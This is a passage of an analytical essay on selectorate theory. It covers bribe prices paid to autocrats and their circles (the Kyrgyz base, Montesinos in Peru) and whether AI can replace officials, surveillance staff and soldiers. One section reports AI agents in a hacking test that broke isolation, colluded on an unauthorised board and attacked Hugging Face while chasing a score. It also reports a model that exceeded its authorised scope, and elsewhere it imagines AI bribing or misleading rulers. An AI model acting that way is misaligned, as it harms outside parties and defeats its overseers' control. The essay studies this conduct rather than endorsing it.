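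A change in the size of the Kyrgyz coalition probably doesn't explain these increases. The Americans had lost their other base in the region, and then a rival buyer appeared. In the example country, suppose another outsider offers the leader 10,000 to refuse the concession. An influencer that wants the concession must now beat that offer as well as compensate her supporters, so it has to pay roughly 10,600 if she has thirty supporters and 12,000 if she has 300. The leader with thirty supporters was 72 percent cheaper than the leader with 300 before the rival offer, but is only about 12 percent cheaper after it. When two governments badly want the same thing, the size of the seller's coalition may hardly affect the price.

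The base also shows why paying a leader's friends can be risky. The new government used the earlier contracts as a reason to renegotiate, so the United States had to buy the same access again from different people.

### Whether the money keeps the seller in office

A violent uprising overthrew Bakiyev in 2010 despite his contracts. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, however, aid should usually help an autocrat stay in power, because she can pass it on to her supporters. This would also benefit a buyer that wants a lasting concession.

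Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, argues that whether outsiders pay less to move states with small coalitions depends on the kind of aid they give. Some aid works like oil revenue because it goes into the leader's budget, or pays for things she would have bought anyway and so frees her money for other uses. Other aid pays for things she would not have bought, such as a school programme run from a separate bank account. Leaders prefer the first kind, so a donor needs less of it to buy a given favour. But a donor that wants the country to become democratic may be willing to give more aid of the second kind, because it is less useful to an autocrat.

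Bermeo tested this on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010. During the Cold War, countries that received more aid were less likely to become more democratic. Donors at the time had little choice but to pay in the form their allies preferred. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for helping to fight communists in Angola, and nobody expected him to spend it on public health. Bermeo found no such link on average after the Cold War, but it persisted for countries of high strategic importance.

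Oil revenue was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War, regardless of a country's strategic importance. So it seems a mistake to treat oil revenue and aid as interchangeable, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did when they tested how free resources affect liberties. Bermeo also re-examined their data on aid and political survival and came to doubt that aid had the effect they reported.

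These results make aid look less harmful than the theory suggests, but they are less reassuring about other influencers. A company that pays bribes, or a misaligned AI with access to money, has no reason to care whether a country becomes democratic. It could pay in whatever form the leader found most useful, so it would need to pay less than a democratic government would for the same concession.

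### What Montesinos paid

Peru in the 1990s had elections, courts, an opposition and private television. President Alberto Fujimori formally needed the support of millions of voters. His intelligence chief, Montesinos, kept him in power partly by bribing the people who were supposed to restrain the president. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the surviving records to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

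| Recipients | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Owners of television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | over $3 million |

The total for judges is a guess, because McMillan and Zoido have no prices for 26 of the judges reportedly bribed. The judges whose bribes are known typically got two or three times their official salary. In Congress, Fujimori's party was about nine seats short of a majority after the 2000 election. Members who agreed to join it signed a receipt, a letter asking for admission to the party, and a promise to follow Montesinos's instructions. One member, advised by her husband, a mayor, held out for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. Montesinos also paid people on his own side, including $30,000 a month to the prime minister.

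He bought all five private television broadcasters and a cable service. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. Newspapers were cheaper. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article.

Together, the three groups in the table cost about $3.5 million a month, or $43 million a year. That is less than a third of the American aid package for the Kyrgyz base. But Montesinos had advantages that an ordinary outsider would lack. He had a secret state budget, he could offer a company a favourable court judgment, and people had good reason to fear him. His bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million a month was reaching the intelligence service by 2000. A foreign company or an AI system without these advantages would probably have had to pay more, and more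 of the people it approached might have reported it.

### Why television cost the most

McMillan and Zoido treat the size of the bribes as a measure of how much each institution could restrain the government. They conclude that television was the strongest check on Montesinos's power, because he paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times what he paid a politician or a judge.

The prices may also reflect how easily he could replace each person he bribed. He needed only about nine of nearly seventy opposition members, so he could pass over anyone who asked for too much. But he needed all of the popular channels, because any one of them could broadcast what he was doing to the whole country. Selectorate theory similarly holds that a leader can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. Politicians could therefore be a strong check as a group even though each one was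 cheap to bribe.

Television owners also had to keep doing what they were paid for, whereas a legislator who had switched parties had already done most of it. Under his contract with Channel 2, Montesinos could review each day's news before it aired, and the channel could not mention any candidate without his written approval. He met the owners at 12.30 every day to plan the evening news.

No court would have enforced such a contract, so Montesinos and the owners needed other ways to trust each other. He paid the channel at the start of each month, and it gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he promised to destroy once the channel had done its part. He also filmed people taking his money. Because he could ruin anyone who changed sides, they had a reason to stay loyal even if a rival offered more. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they fear losing future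 rewards, but in Peru the fear of exposure probably mattered as well.

The tapes also brought down the scheme. In September 2000, Channel N, the only channel Montesinos had not bribed, broadcast one that showed him paying an opposition politician, Alberto Kouri, to switch sides. Kouri's price was $15,000 a month. Channel N was a small cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, so Montesinos may have thought it was not worth buying. But the tape became a national scandal, and the government fell less than four months after an election that many people already considered rigged. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and more than 1,400 Peruvians later faced criminal charges.

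Bribing a few dozen important people gave Montesinos a great deal of control over a state with millions of voters, but only while the voters didn't know about the bribes. An autocrat who sells a policy has less to fear from publicity. Kyrgyz politicians complained openly about who was profiting from the American base, and the United States still kept the base.

### Leaders who were never paid

The aid figures and Montesinos's receipts both record completed deals and usually leave out refused offers. They can show what willing sellers received, but not how many people an influencer would have to approach to find one, or how often an approach would end in exposure.

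They are even less informative about an influencer that persuades a leader instead of paying her. If an adviser convinces her, honestly or by lying, that a foreign base is good for the country, she makes the concession without being paid. In Carter and Stone's data, her government would look as if it sincerely agreed with the United States.

The price outsiders pay for a concession is therefore a poor guide to how easily an AI system could mislead the leader who makes it. That probably depends on whether she has other sources of information and whether anyone around her dares to contradict the system. A leader with thirty supporters might have fewer such sources and fewer people willing to object than one with 300, but none of these studies measures either.

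Of the people in these records, Montesinos most resembles the untrustworthy adviser whom Harari fears. Fujimori came to office in 1990 with no party and no experience, and Montesinos connected him to the army. His biographers report that Montesinos liked to boast that the president was "completely malleable" and did nothing without his knowledge. But Montesinos also had tapes that could destroy Fujimori, so the president may have kept him on as much from fear as from trust. An AI system with access to a ruler's private messages could gain the same kind of hold over the ruler.

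## Whether AI can yet replace officials and soldiers, and whether it obeys

Montesinos was hard to replace because he managed the army, the judges and the press, and Fujimori could not have done that work himself. An AI system could replace such a man only if it could do his work, and it would make the ruler more independent only if it also obeyed. Governments announced many AI projects in 2025 and 2026 but have put far fewer into use. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems obey comes from AI companies rather than states.

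### Half of the Emirati government

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, promised to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he calls AI an "executive partner" that makes decisions and acts on them.

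Seven months later, the government was still mostly preparing. It presented its first agents for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In August, about a hundred officials attended a workshop that opened the plan's work on strategy, ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports.

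The cabinet approved the strategy on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will let residents ask for government services in their own words from March 2027. Two days later the government named the first 17 partners for FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). None of these announcements includes the share of operations that agents already handle.

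The target also seems to have become easier to meet. In April the plan was to move half of all operations to agentic AI. The version in state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026) refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at a finance company, had told Computer Weekly that 50 percent was achievable if it included services in which AI only assists. He thought trust and accountability problems would hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

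Ministers deny that they want to replace anyone. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who chairs the project's national committee, says in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* that agentic AI "does not replace people". A ruler who did plan to replace her officials would have good reason to say the same. But WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships to build Agentic AI expertise across federal government* (2026) describes a programme to retrain more than 80,000 federal employees, which the government would have little reason to fund if most of them were about to lose their jobs.

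The plan hardly affects the people the country's rulers most need. The ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs attended the cabinet meeting that approved the strategy, and all belong to the ruling families of Abu Dhabi or Dubai. Agents that process permits will not make them dispensable. But the Presidential Court, which works directly for the president, plans to move 75 percent of its services to agents within two years. If those services include preparing his papers, the agents could influence what he reads.

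### Russian officials and the president's phone-in

In April 2025 Maksut Shadaev, Russia's minister of digital development, made the even bolder claim that AI could "definitely" replace half of the country's officials, though not its doctors or teachers (www1.ru, *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%*, 2025). By June 2026 he was complaining that very few officials used AI every day, even though they could get powerful tools for free, and his ministry was considering making AI skills compulsory for them (Interfax, *Шадаев предложил добавить к обязательным требованиям для чиновников владение инструментами ИИ*, 2026).

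Other evidence from Russia suggests slow adoption. CNews' *Госслужащим пока не нужен искусственный интеллект* (2026) reports that a consultancy reviewed 321 civil service vacancies and found that 53 mentioned Microsoft Excel and only one required knowledge of AI. Vacancies are an imperfect measure, since a ministry that planned to automate a post would probably not advertise it. In Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине*, the finance minister says that AI may allow cuts in the public sector, but adoption has been slower than he would like. Vedomosti's *Мишустин* (2026) reports that, as of late November, the government was still testing AI agents for state employees.

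Some governments have already ordered job cuts, though AI's part in them is unclear. Inc. Russia reports that the governor of Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, ordered a 15 percent cut in his government's staff by the end of 2026 and attributed it to AI. His officials were still drawing up common standards for the data for the AI to process. In Uzbekistan, a presidential decree abolished 2,141 management posts from November 2025. The decree linked the cuts to digitalisation but did not state that AI would do each job. The largest cuts fell on bodies such as the tax committee and the ministries of water and agriculture, not on the security services.

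The Futian district of Shenzhen, in China, is a better example of what AI does in an office. In February 2025 it introduced 70 digital "employees" based on the DeepSeek-R1 model. The district says they raised the share of residents' requests that reach the right department from 70 to 95 percent. This is useful clerical work, but rulers don't depend on it to stay in power.

In Moscow, AI works closer to the ruler. GigaChat, a model from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, is answering some of the calls for President Vladimir Putin's annual phone-in on 10 December 2026. Interfax's *Песков рассказал о расширении функционала ИИ при подготовке прямой линии с Путиным* (2026) reports that it does the work of several hundred operators. It talks to each caller for up to half an hour, summarizes the complaint and identifies the department responsible. It does not yet send complaints to ministries by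 itself.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also said in October that the president's staff do not use AI to prepare reports for him, but use it "quite actively" to process reference material. The day before, Putin had joked that instead of AI he uses his staff, who use everything humanity has invented (Aleshin, 2026, *Песков*).

Harari's untrustworthy adviser might not need to write the final report. If a model left an awkward fact out of the reference material, the aide who wrote the report might never learn of it. Putin's aides can still check the material against other sources, and so many people handle it that someone might notice a consistent bias. Even so, the Kremlin already uses AI at two points between the public and the president, though most of its civil servants hardly use it.

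### Half the work and half the supporters

Even if AI did half of a government's work, the winning coalition (W) would not necessarily shrink by half. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in each of the 300 posts that the example country's leader depends on. A general might let software plan his supplies and write his reports, but he would still command the garrison. If every supporter keeps the part of his job that could bring the leader down, W remains 300.

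The leader might instead merge the posts in pairs, so that one person does what is left of two jobs. W would fall to 150. Her price for a policy that lowers each resident's satisfaction by c units per round would fall from 2,000c to about 1,400c. But she would have to give one general command of two garrisons, which few rulers who worry about coups would want to do.

### Searching a million people and watching 300

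AI can do some of the work of informers and investigators. China's anti-corruption system Zero Trust flagged thousands of officials before local governments rolled it back under pressure from the bureaucracy, which suggests that they still needed the officials more than the software.

Finding plotters among the general public is harder because there are so few of them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If an officer needs half an hour to check each file, checking them all would take about thirty officers a month. If the government skips the checks and arrests everyone flagged, it will arrest about a thousand innocent people for every real threat.

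The article's conclusion that more computing power cannot solve this problem seems too strong. If the system were 99.99 percent accurate, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, and one officer could check them in little more than a week. The article's other two arguments are more convincing. People who know that a system searches for certain words or movements avoid them, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when superiors reward calm and exaggerating threats when superiors reward vigilance.

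The people who operate a system can use it for their own purposes. During the pandemic, Chinese residents had health codes on their phones, and a red code could stop them from travelling. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting. The software did what the local officials wanted, but the resulting scandal damaged the national government's reputation too.

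The scarcity of guilty people is much less of a problem when a ruler watches her own supporters. If three of her 300 supporters are plotting, a system that is 99 percent accurate will probably catch all three and falsely accuse about three others. About half of the supporters it flags would be guilty, compared with one in a thousand of the people it flags among the general public. The ruler also already has her supporters' photographs, phone numbers and travel records, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already knows. In 2019, the facial recognition system in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest.

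This surveillance might reduce a ruler's dependence on her security chief, but it could also make her remaining supporters less loyal. If she purged all six people flagged, the others would learn that innocence does not protect them. Senior plotters are also likely to hide better than ordinary protesters, especially if one of them runs the surveillance.

### Who stops an uprising

Iran's experience suggests that cameras are a poor substitute for armed men. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Many women went on breaking it, and in January 2026 millions joined protests in all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes the government's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and says more than 30,000 people may have died. The government's use of foreign fighters shows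 that it still had good reason to keep its own soldiers loyal.

China has far more advanced surveillance, yet it too relies on a great many people. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. They also cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests and has found that dissent keeps rising. They acknowledge that this does not prove the surveillance is ineffective, since there might have been even more protests without it.

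They think AI will make the most difference in countries that never had such a network. A government there can now buy a ready-made surveillance system, whereas China spent decades building its own. It might never need a security chief with thousands of informers. AI could therefore keep W from growing in a new autocracy, even if it does little to shrink W in an old one.

Surveillance can also reduce the need for police by frightening people. Residents who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves, whether or not it does. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this a bluff that collapses once enough people see the system fail. The fear also deprives the ruler of information, because people hide their grievances. She might dismiss some police during quiet years and then find that she still needs them in an uprising.

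Machines have gone further in replacing soldiers on the battlefield. Russia and Ukraine each built more than a million drones in 2024, but both still recruited very large numbers of soldiers. Most drones need someone to launch, steer and repair them, and an operator can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. Protecting a ruler also involves different work, such as arresting a minister without killing him or holding a television station for a week. No government has publicly replaced its palace guard or riot police with machines.

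### Agents that exceeded their orders

The best-documented case of mass disobedience by AI happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described it the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

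The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A coup can be over in a day, and a ruler with fewer experts than OpenAI might take even longer to notice that her AI officials were working together against her wishes.

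The agents had not changed sides, however. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. They were also in a hacking test, so the incident is weaker evidence of how an agent that processes tax returns would behave. Like the Chinese officials who manipulate figures on unrest, they pursued a good score in ways that their superiors did not want. If a ruler judged her AI police by the number of plots they uncovered, they might invent plots.

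The incident also gives some idea of how far similar agents act together. In the earlier example, AI filled 270 of a leader's 300 posts, and she needed 200 filled to stay in office. At OpenAI, about 58 percent of the agents took part and 500 did not. If the same share of the 270 deserted, 112 would remain. With her 30 human officials, the leader would have only 142 posts filled and would lose office, even though no single decision had moved all the agents at once.

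OpenAI's next model raised a similar concern. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The tests found the problem before release, which is reassuring, but a ruler would need very high reliability. If each of her 270 AI officials made forty decisions a day and stayed within its authority in 99.99 percent of them, one of the officials would still exceed its authority about once a day.

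Most of these breaches would be trivial, and human officials exceed their authority too. A ruler could accept them in a permit office but would be much less willing to accept them from armed drones outside her palace. The posts that matter most to W will therefore probably be among the last a cautious ruler automates.

An AI that obeys its developer may not obey the ruler. A company might train its model to refuse to help with a massacre or a coup, and a model that reliably followed that training would fail the ruler when she needed it. This gives autocrats a reason to prefer models from their own country. The agents Russia is testing for its civil servants are domestic, and Vedomosti quotes a Kremlin official who wants Russian AI to reflect traditional values.

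An honest AI official could also cost a ruler money. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual "minister" called Diella to oversee public contracts and promised it would make them completely free of corruption. This may be popular in a democracy like Albania. But an autocrat often pays her supporters with public contracts, so if an AI system awarded them honestly, she would have to overrule it or find another way to pay.

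### Signs of a shrinking coalition

If AI began to shrink a real ruler's coalition, outsiders would have to infer it from how she treated the people she used to need. A general cut in the security services' pay could be a misleading sign, as the example country shows. The table compares the leader's position before automation with two cases in which she manages with 30 supporters instead of 300.

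| | Private goods per supporter | Total cost of private goods | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, with 300 supporters | 43 | 13,000 | 352 |
| She and any challenger each need 30 | 347 | 10,400 | 229 |
| She needs 30, but a challenger needs 300 | 75 | 2,300 | 207 |

In both cases the total falls, but each remaining supporter gets more. The pattern to look for is therefore a security service in which most commanders lose their posts and privileges, a few become richer, and the ruler survives. If everyone's pay falls and nobody leaves, the ruler may just have learned whom she can trust, as Melnick and colleagues would predict for a long-serving ruler.

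An outsider can't learn much of this from official salaries, because they leave out many private goods. A fall in the number of soldiers can also mislead. Many rulers keep the army weak and expand a separate guard, so an outsider would have to count the members of all the armed services. The number might also fall because the ruler is short of money or a war is ending. And if the savings went to a small group of well-paid engineers, the ruler might only have exchanged one set of supporters for another.

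Timing would help to show whether a ruler cut her guard because of automation or poverty. Automation would be the more likely cause if she cut it soon after machines took over its duties and kept it small through several years of good revenue. The cuts reported from Khabarovsk and Uzbekistan fall well short of this evidence because they affect civil offices.

Even a lasting cut might show only that the ruler felt safe, perhaps wrongly. Stronger evidence would come from a crisis in which the ruler's soldiers refused an order. If an army turned against its president, as Egypt's did against Mubarak, and he stayed in office because machines controlled the streets for him, the generals would no longer have been part of his winning coalition.
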